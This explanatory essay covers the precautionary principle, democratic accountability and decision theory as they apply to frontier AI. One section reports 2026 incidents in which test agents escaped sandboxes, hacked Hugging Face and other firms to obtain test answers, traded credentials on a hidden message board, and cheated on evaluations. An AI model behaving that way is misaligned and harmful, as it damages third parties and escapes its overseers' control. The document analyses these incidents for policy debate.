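# The precautionary principle and democratic accountability in AI development

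## The precautionary principle, frontier AI and who decides

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it scientifically. It began in environmental law and spread to food safety, public health and trade. Politicians, researchers and technology workers now debate whether something like it should bind the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. As of late 2026, the company building a system usually decides how much risk is acceptable.

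### Where the principle came from

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, meaning care taken in advance. In the 1970s, German lawmakers responded to degraded forests and a polluted sea with clean-air legislation that banned certain substances suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was still inconclusive. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral argument for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wrote that technology had extended the reach of human action so far that ethics now had to count effects in the distant future and protect the conditions for humanity's survival. In 1988, Konrad von Moltke described the German concept for British readers and translated its name into English.

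The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. In such cases, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify putting off cost-effective protection.

In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met for three days at Wingspread, a conference center in Racine, Wisconsin. Their statement goes further than Rio, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity,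 rather than the public". Lawyers therefore class Rio as a weak version of the principle and Wingspread as a strong one.

The principle's legal force varies by place. The European Union's treaties base environmental policy on it, and EU courts have made it a general principle of EU law. American negotiators have preferred the term precautionary "approach", because a court can enforce a legal principle. The Rio and Wingspread texts both concern the environment, and Wingspread adds human health. Neither mentions AI, so anyone who invokes them against AI developers is extending them by analogy and still has to argue that the analogy holds.

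### Frontier AI and its vocabulary

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a system that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Each system is built around a model, a program that a company has trained on very large amounts of data. An agent is a model that a developer has set up to work through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

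By late 2026, AI agents write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that in July a model helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Models also find security flaws that human engineers had missed. But their conduct is less dependable than their skill. CNAS reports that on the hardest tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, at least one in six successful completions involved cheating, and that every frontier model in a recent round of British government tests either cheated or tried to.

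AI companies have access to their strongest models before the public does. CNAS estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not anyone outside gets access. Some of that work is AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with people doing less and less of the work. Some researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, although legal definitions of the term vary.

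Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A system that pursues a badly specified goal and that its operators cannot stop would qualify, even if it is neither superintelligent nor hostile. The language of precaution fits this case more readily than most AI harms because a lasting loss of control over a very capable system might be irreversible.

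### The incidents of summer 2026

Until the summer of 2026, loss of control over AI was mostly a subject for theory and laboratory tests. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police. On July 21 OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models.

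OpenAI had been measuring how well several models, including a research model it never intended to release, could exploit vulnerable software. To see their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards in its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal service for downloading approved software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions over several days, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. OpenAI later established in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this improved the agents' scores.

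The intrusion reached deep but did modest damage. The agents took credentials for internal services, which Hugging Face revoked. The only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test and some technical records of search queries, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also found that the models had entered four accounts on other companies' services. Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

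Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by searching 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real in all four runs, and it carried on.
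- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In September the company added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and then tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but the abort command did not work. The model then entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.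 According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Meta's case came to light in early August. One of its models got online during a test and exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the firm that ran the test. Irregular had also built the environments in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. Its spokesperson told reporters that the Meta case involved no escape from a sealed environment and no sophisticated hacking, according to Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

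By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had already opened inquiries into the OpenAI case. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help limit the speed of development, and some lawmakers had proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for dangerous systems.

### Configuration error or loss of control

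People who accept the same facts disagree about how to describe them. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) blames ordinary management failures and finds no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents. It bases this argument on the sequence of events. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access on May 26 but did not shut anything down. A monitoring alert on June 27 exposed an improvised message board through which some 1,200 agents were trading files and credentials, and staff advised that the test could continue. After a more serious alert on July 5, the company made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later, shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues worry that describing the agents as rogue gives the company a legal defense, because managers aren't blamed for what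 they could not have foreseen.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a related objection. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes a post in which Khlaaf argues that to speak of "loss of human control" is to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that people assigned. Khlaaf also told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Anthropic judged its own three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model's behavior match what people intend).

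CNAS sees the Hugging Face break-in as the moment the danger passed "from theory to reality". OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI also gave a less damning account of the missed signals, saying that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

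Configuration error explains the Meta case well, and most of what happened at Anthropic, where someone had left open access that the instructions said did not exist. It does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. It explains even less of the OpenAI case, where the models gained access by exploiting a flaw that the company did not know about. OpenAI could still shut its models down. It connected them to the attack on July 20, switched off the research models on July 23 and found the last copy still running on July 29. The shutdown was slow, but the loss of control was temporary. The record supports both the charge of poor management and the worry about what stronger models would do under equally poor management.

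### Who answers to whom

Most of what outsiders know about the OpenAI case comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and one investigation by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. Nguyen and colleagues note that the investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went. Such gaps matter because accountability requires one party to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Accountability is democratic when voters elect that second party or elected bodies oversee it.

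Publishing a frank report is only part of accountability. OpenAI explained itself at length in July and August, but it did so voluntarily. Booth reports that the new state laws in California and New York require disclosure only of incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general can ask questions that the company would rather avoid. In November, it was still unclear whether consequences would follow.

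Companies make most of the earlier decisions alone. They choose what to train, which safeguards to remove for a test, whether to resume after an alarm, and when a model is fit for release. No US federal rule requires them to report on incidents or internal models, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A presidential order of June 2026 gives the federal government up to 30 days to review an unreleased model, but only if the developer agrees. Governments elsewhere also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. According to Muncaster, the *Financial Times* revealed in September that Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, complained that Britain could not lead on AI security without testing such models before release.

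What precaution requires of a developer is a separate question from who has the authority to set the acceptable risk. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls. Those steps were cautious, but OpenAI chose them itself and could reverse them. An elected legislature with full authority over AI might hear all the evidence and still choose fewer restrictions. It would have unexpected support from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who told CBS News that keeping powerful models behind closed doors "isn't really a solution" and asked for more models that anyone can download.

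## The parts of a precautionary rule

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that every version of the principle has three parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell summarize the analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). The harm condition names the damage that an activity might cause. The knowledge condition sets how well established the link between the activity and the damage has to be. The remedy is what should follow, from funding research into alternatives to ending the activity. When an activity meets both conditions, the rule requires the remedy. Anyone who asks an AI developer to take precautions therefore has to specify all three parts.

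The Rio and Wingspread wordings both fit this pattern. So does a version for catastrophes that the philosopher Daniel Steel favors, according to Boyer's (2019) review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
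| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not yet fully established | Take precautionary measures; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Steel's catastrophe version | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause it | Phase out the activity or significantly restrict it |

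Suppose a company plans to hand most of its AI research to a model. Critics can describe a plausible mechanism by which this would lead to loss of control, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Applied to AI, Rio's wording would let the project go ahead but stop the company from using the lack of proof as a reason to delay cost-effective safeguards. Wingspread's wording would also require the company to show that the project was safe. Steel's version would restrict the project because of the plausible mechanism alone.

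Changing any one part of Steel's version changes what the rule requires. If the knowledge condition required evidence that loss of control was likely, the rule would not apply. If the harm condition covered any harm at all, the rule would also apply to a chatbot that gives poor medical advice. If the remedy were independent research, the company could continue in the meantime. Two people can therefore both favor "the precautionary principle" for AI, agree on the facts, and want opposite policies.

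In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows a scale from Richard Stewart that is finer than the division into weak versions, such as Rio, and strong ones, such as Wingspread. Under the mildest rule, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. A stricter rule keeps an activity a safe margin below the level at which anyone has found harm. The third rule requires operators to use the best available technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk, and the strictest prohibits the activity unless they can show this. For weak versions, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Slight evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

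Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread text does not specify who must take precautionary measures or pay for them. The text also does not define a precautionary measure. A developer worried about a model could decide not to train it, seal the test environment to make an accident less likely, keep a reliable means of shutdown to limit the damage, or set money aside for repairs. All of these could count as precautions, and they differ enormously in cost.

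### Rules for deciding, proving and believing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes rules about what to do, rules about how to reach a decision, and rules about what to believe. Bravo (2023), in *Navigating Through the Precautionary Principle(s)*, reads Wingspread's call for measures as a rule about what to do and Rio as a rule about how to reach a decision. Rio limits the arguments that governments may use, but it does not prescribe a policy.

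The most familiar rule of procedure assigns the burden of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company that bears this burden has to prove its product safe only to an agreed threshold, and the real argument is about where to set it. Critics sometimes misread the rule as requiring proof beyond all doubt, which would stop nearly everything. Having to show safety also gives a company a reason to gather evidence, which it may prefer not to do if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version on this ground, arguing that it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks they create. The argument is particularly strong for frontier AI because the developers hold most of the evidence.

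As a rule about belief, the principle is to risk false alarms rather than miss real dangers. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false positives, claims of an effect that does not exist, but a regulator may have more to fear from a false negative, such as declaring a poison harmless. Toxicologists apply this preference when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. An evaluator of AI models could similarly assume that a model can do somewhat more than it did in the test. People can act on a safety factor until better data arrive without believing it, so the preference need not distort their picture of the world, as some critics say it does.

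### The paralysis objection

Critics argue that weak versions of the principle are trivial and that strong versions forbid everything. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could take no precautions and still comply with the Rio Declaration, as long as it never gave scientific uncertainty as its reason. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives the weak version a larger role, which is to exclude any decision method that stalls when the science is uncertain. A cost-benefit analysis that cannot start without numerical probabilities would be one example.

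Sunstein's main target is a strong rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance at all, because the activity, regulating it and doing nothing all create risks, and the rule therefore forbids all three. Many critics object instead that such a rule would be ruinously expensive.

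In ordinary regulation, long trials that keep bad drugs off the market also keep good ones from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 the US government considered cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million and save between five and 112 lives a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would push some people onto private wells, where the water contained even more arsenic.

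Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. Sunstein developed the argument in the book *Laws of Fear*, whose final chapter, *A Concluding Note* (2005), offers the 2003 war against Iraq as a possible case of a precaution that increased danger. The book makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, Sunstein finds merit in maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A permanent loss of control over AI could well be such a risk.

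Defenders reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. Alan Randall, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the objection tacitly assumes that every risk triggers the rule and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most official texts apply only to serious harm. Steel argues from history that in environmental policy, long and harmful delays have been common, while rushed regulations that did serious damage have been rare. Boyer notes that this record concerns health and the environment, and that Steel applies the principle more widely. The record supports a precautionary rule for AI only if governments tend to err toward delay there too.

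### Steel's reply

Steel does not think that limiting the principle to serious, reasonably well-supported threats stops it from contradicting itself, because the harm from a precaution can meet the same standard. Considering only the danger that prompted the decision does not help either, because it ignores side effects that a sensible person would want to know about.

Steel relies instead on proportionality, which requires the remedy to match the severity and plausibility of the threat. Steel defines this requirement through two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule cannot recommend a precaution and also recommend against it under the same harm and knowledge conditions. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To apply the tests, decision-makers start with a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the harm. They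 then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

A rule that restricts any activity with a plausible path to catastrophe might cover nuclear reactors, because of the risk of an accident. But if banning reactors would lead to more coal burning, and that has its own plausible path to climate catastrophe, the rule cannot justify the ban. It could still justify stronger containment buildings, because they carry no comparable danger. If two designs protected people equally well, the rule would call for the cheaper one. On this reading, Sunstein's examples are precautions that need to be checked for side effects, and many precautions will pass that check.

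### When acting and waiting could both be catastrophic

The reply is less convincing when the stakes are extreme on both sides. *Precautionary Principle* (Munthe 2020) says that precaution is especially complex when people want a risky technology as protection against something else, as with nuclear power and climate change. A long halt to frontier AI training raises a similar difficulty. Supporters can describe a path from further training to loss of control, while opponents can describe a path from the halt to disaster, in which developers in another country carry on with fewer safeguards and lose control of a stronger system. If both paths are plausible, and the rule requires only a plausible path, the halt fails Steel's consistency test.

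Decision-makers could respond by demanding better evidence, so that only one of the dangers qualifies. This works if the evidence for one danger is much stronger than for the other, but it weakens protection against dangers that nobody has had time to study, a serious drawback in a field that changes month by month. They could instead narrow the definition of harm. If only a permanent loss of human control counted, the medical advances that a halt might delay would not count as a reason against the halt, however many lives they could have saved. Choosing that definition is a value judgment that safety tests cannot settle.

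A narrower remedy is more promising. A developer could seal its test environments, make sure it can shut down every running copy of a model, and keep a new model out of internal work until outsiders have examined it. These steps might take weeks. A critic who called them catastrophic would have to show how a few weeks' delay could plausibly lead to disaster, which is much harder than showing how a ten-year halt could. The steps would also produce information about the threat, which Randall considers part of a remedy's purpose.

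But there may be no narrower remedy that works. If the two dangers are also equally plausible and equally bad, no version of the rule can consistently recommend either the halt or further training. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify an action in such cases. This avoids the contradiction but provides no guidance, so a government would need some other way to choose.

### How plausible a threat must be

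The lowest possible standard is that nobody can rule the harm out. Manson called a rule that demands a remedy on this basis the "catastrophe principle" and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because eternal punishment for unbelief is possible. The usual objection is that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, anyone can imagine a catastrophe that follows from any given precaution, so a rule that responds to every conceivable catastrophe recommends each precaution and its opposite. Munthe rejects an absolute ban on risking human extinction for the related reason that every available option carries some slight risk of it.

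*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that if risk is calculated as probability times severity, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would dominate the assessment, because its severity looks infinite. British safety regulation deals with this problem by asking for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets operators stop when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To use that standard, a developer must have some idea of how much each extra safeguard helps.

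According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. These might show that the hypothesis fits with established knowledge, explains known facts or describes something similar to a past event. The threat does not have to be likely, and Resnik would accept even threats that seem nearly impossible. Steel similarly asks for a plausible mechanism.

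Some developers set a stricter test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that treats a catastrophic outcome as plausible only if it can identify a causal pathway and define at least one threat scenario that it can simulate. The company focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons to avoid spreading its efforts across more theoretical risks. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence a rule requires before it applies, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases it was written for.

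Loss of control meets Resnik's standard more easily than it did before the summer of 2026, because the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment is a precedent for an early step on the pathway. The later steps, in which people try to stop a system and permanently fail, still have no precedent.

Even a precise standard of evidence has to combine how likely a harm is with how sure anyone can be of that estimate. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, imagine two activities that threaten a species of salmon. Regulators know for certain that one has a 30 percent chance of wiping out the species, and they have a weakly supported belief that the other has an 80 percent chance. A rule that asks only for "sufficient evidence" does not settle which activity to restrict.

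Carter and Peterson also ask whether less evidence should be enough when the stakes are higher. A fixed standard of evidence makes it hard to explain why irreversible catastrophes deserve special treatment, but a standard that varies with the stakes requires someone to decide how bad the harm would be. An environmental regulator may think the loss of a salmon species is severe, while a construction company that wants to build in its habitat does not. If anyone's alarm could lower the standard, it would be lowered almost everywhere. Human extinction avoids much of this difficulty because developers would suffer it along with everyone else. People do disagree about the severity of smaller AI harms, and the company that profits from a system is poorly placed to judge them.

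### Precaution in European and American law

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. The European Commission set out its interpretation in a communication of February 2000, which Sunstein describes. Regulators may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harm and a scientific evaluation has left the risk uncertain. Their measures must be proportionate, nondiscriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, and they must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission gives health priority over economic considerations but accepts that regulators can rarely reduce a risk to zero. It lets them place the burden of proof on a producer in particular cases but not as a general rule. This interpretation is much milder than the Wingspread statement,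 and Sunstein finds most of it sensible.

The United States has no general precautionary principle, and its Supreme Court was more demanding in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted workplace exposure from ten parts per million to one. It had little direct evidence of harm at the old limit, and relied on the assumption that no exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe. The court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion held that the agency first had to show that existing exposure levels more likely than not posed a significant risk.

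Stevens gave a rough idea of what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well. In Manson's terms, the decision set a demanding knowledge condition, and it left the burden of proof with the regulator. But Stevens allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions when interpreting its data, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

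The benzene decision interpreted only one workplace safety law, and other American laws are more cautious. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". Also in 1980, a federal appeals court upheld limits on airborne lead under that act, and held that the agency did not have to show a medical consensus that the effects were clearly harmful. Europe is also stricter than the United States on only some risks. Sunstein cites research which found that Europe had been more precautionary about hormones in beef, while the United States had been more precautionary about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

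Neither Article 191 nor the benzene decision settles how a government should regulate frontier AI. If Congress required a finding of significant risk before a regulator could act, the regulator would need evidence that is mostly held by developers. Congress could instead write a margin of safety into an AI law, as it did for air pollution, and let the regulator act on much less evidence.

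## Deciding when the probability of disaster is unknown

A regulator who sets a safety margin for a chemical can usually start from a dose that did not harm animals. Nobody has comparable data on a permanent loss of control over AI, and experts disagree about how likely it is. A government that takes the danger seriously must still choose between letting developers go ahead and making them wait. Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain results, offers several methods, which can lead to opposite choices.

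### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because the wheel fixes the odds. John Maynard Keynes, who drew a similar distinction, gave the prospect of a European war as a case where nobody has any basis for calculating a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, a person can list the possible outcomes of a choice but cannot assign probabilities to them. Someone who cannot even list the outcomes is in a state of ignorance.

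Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which a regulator might know only that the chance of a catastrophe lies between 1 and 5 percent. Bounds are sometimes enough to settle a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method, breakeven analysis, fails when the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to something enormous. Advanced AI may be such a case. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

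Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that the way two pet Labradors respond to cars and strangers also implies probabilities, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Others propose treating all outcomes as equally likely when there is no information about them. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, because a lack of information is not evidence that the chances are equal.

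### A worked example

Suppose that a society can build a powerful AI system now or wait. Building now brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it ends in disaster, which has probability p. Waiting costs C and lowers the probability of disaster to q. The expected value of each option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Build now: (1 − p)G − pL, which equals G − p(G + L)
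- Wait: G − q(G + L) − C

Waiting is therefore better when (p − q)(G + L) is greater than C. We add G and L because a disaster brings the loss and also destroys the gain.

Suppose G is 1 and C is 0.2, so waiting reduces the gain by a fifth. If L is 100, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.2 percentage points. If L is 10, it has to lower the risk by about 1.8 points.

The condition depends on the difference between p and q, not on the size of p. A regulator who cannot say whether the risk is 2 percent or 30 percent might still have good reason to think that six months of testing would reduce it by one percentage point. The level of risk matters more if the society can also abandon the project. If abandoning it has a value of zero and L is 100, abandoning it is better than building now when p exceeds about 1 percent.

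Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, regardless of their probabilities. The worst outcome is −100 for building now and −100.2 for waiting, because the disaster might still happen after the society has lost 0.2 from the delay. Maximin therefore favors building now, even if waiting would cut the risk from 50 percent to one in a million. It favors waiting only if waiting removes every chance of disaster, in which case the worst outcome of waiting is a gain of 0.8.

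This is an odd result for a rule with a reputation for extreme caution. Maximin ranks abandoning the project above both other options if abandoning it is possible and carries no danger. But it assigns no value to a precaution that makes disaster less likely without ruling it out, as most safety measures do.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions for using maximin in 2006. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's opening example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities would be foolish to choose A. Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice:

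1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes invented catastrophes. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is already making a rough judgment of probability. Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Gardiner also thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops met the conditions, an example Sunstein now finds badly out of date.

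For frontier AI, the first and third conditions are fairly easy to defend, but the second is not. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. When the second condition holds, maximin risks being trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to escape a possible catastrophe. When it doesn't, following maximin can be ruinous, because a society that spent whatever it took to remove one catastrophic hazard of unknown probability might have nothing left to address a very serious hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

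Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, a willingness to give up any gain to avoid even the smallest chance of a bad outcome. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes people know the chance is small. A stronger objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

Sunstein's own test is based on how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Decision-makers can roughly estimate both even when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose one option could yield anything from −5 to 10 and another anything from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first, which makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but much less sense if it is trivial. The worked example fails this test because the difference between −100 and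 −100.2 is too small to be a good reason to build now.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is one of his examples, and he accepts that this approach may lead to too many precautions. He also warns regulators to consider the best cases, which "may promise miracles". He offers no formula for weighing a possible miracle against a possible catastrophe, and says that the hardest cases require judgment.

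### Does precaution conflict with rational choice?

The paralysis objection was that a strong precautionary rule forbids every option. The philosopher Martin Peterson made a different criticism in 2006. He proved that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the principle.

The first theorem concerns a version of the principle that rejects whichever option is more likely to have a fatal outcome and treats two options as equally good if the likelihoods are the same. Two projects might each have a 1 percent chance of ending fatally. The first has a 0.9 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the second has those chances reversed. This version treats the projects as equally good because it ignores differences among catastrophes.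 It fails because the first project is clearly better under Peterson's further requirement that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely.

The second theorem is harder to escape. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four requirements:

- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
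- **Trade-offs.** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the change. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** Preferences cover every pair of options and are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

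No set of preferences can meet all four conditions. Peterson concludes that the first must be rejected, and that the precautionary principle cannot serve as a rule for choosing actions. It might still guide what people believe or how they make decisions.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its premises. One objection is that Peterson assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, nobody who approved chlorofluorocarbons had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome. Another objection is that the trade-off requirement assumes ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe, which defenders of precaution deny. If so, the conflict between the two requirements is unsurprising.

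Boyer-Kassem's third objection concerns two ways to repair a leaking nuclear reactor. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method has one scenario that kills the repair team, with a probability of 5 percent. The second has eight such scenarios with a probability of 2 percent each, or 16 percent in total. Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each method, so it recommends the second, which is more than three times as dangerous. Boyer-Kassem infers that the theorem refutes a caricature of the precautionary principle, and conjectures that a better version would be consistent.

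Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that a conflict remains under much weaker assumptions, even if people cannot compare every pair of events by likelihood or every pair of options by value. Stewart drops dominance and ordering, and assumes only that at least one option in any set is acceptable. The precautionary requirement now covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome, and it counts that outcome's total likelihood, so the reactor example no longer applies.

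The trade-off requirement becomes very modest. It requires only that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option with a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Suppose that two AI projects could each lead to a cure for most diseases, to nothing much, or to disaster. One is far more likely to produce the cure, but it has a 2 percent chance of disaster, compared with 1 percent for the other. If that difference counts as sufficient, the precautionary requirement rules out this project and every other project like it, however large the benefit. Anyone who would accept even one such project has to give up the precautionary requirement.

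Defenders of precaution can still hold that no benefit justifies a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe. This position is consistent but very demanding. Stewart admits that the new results will not satisfy everyone who wants the precautionary principle to cover unknown outcomes, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use unless people can describe the outcomes at least roughly. The theorems do not apply to versions of the principle that govern procedure or the burden of proof.

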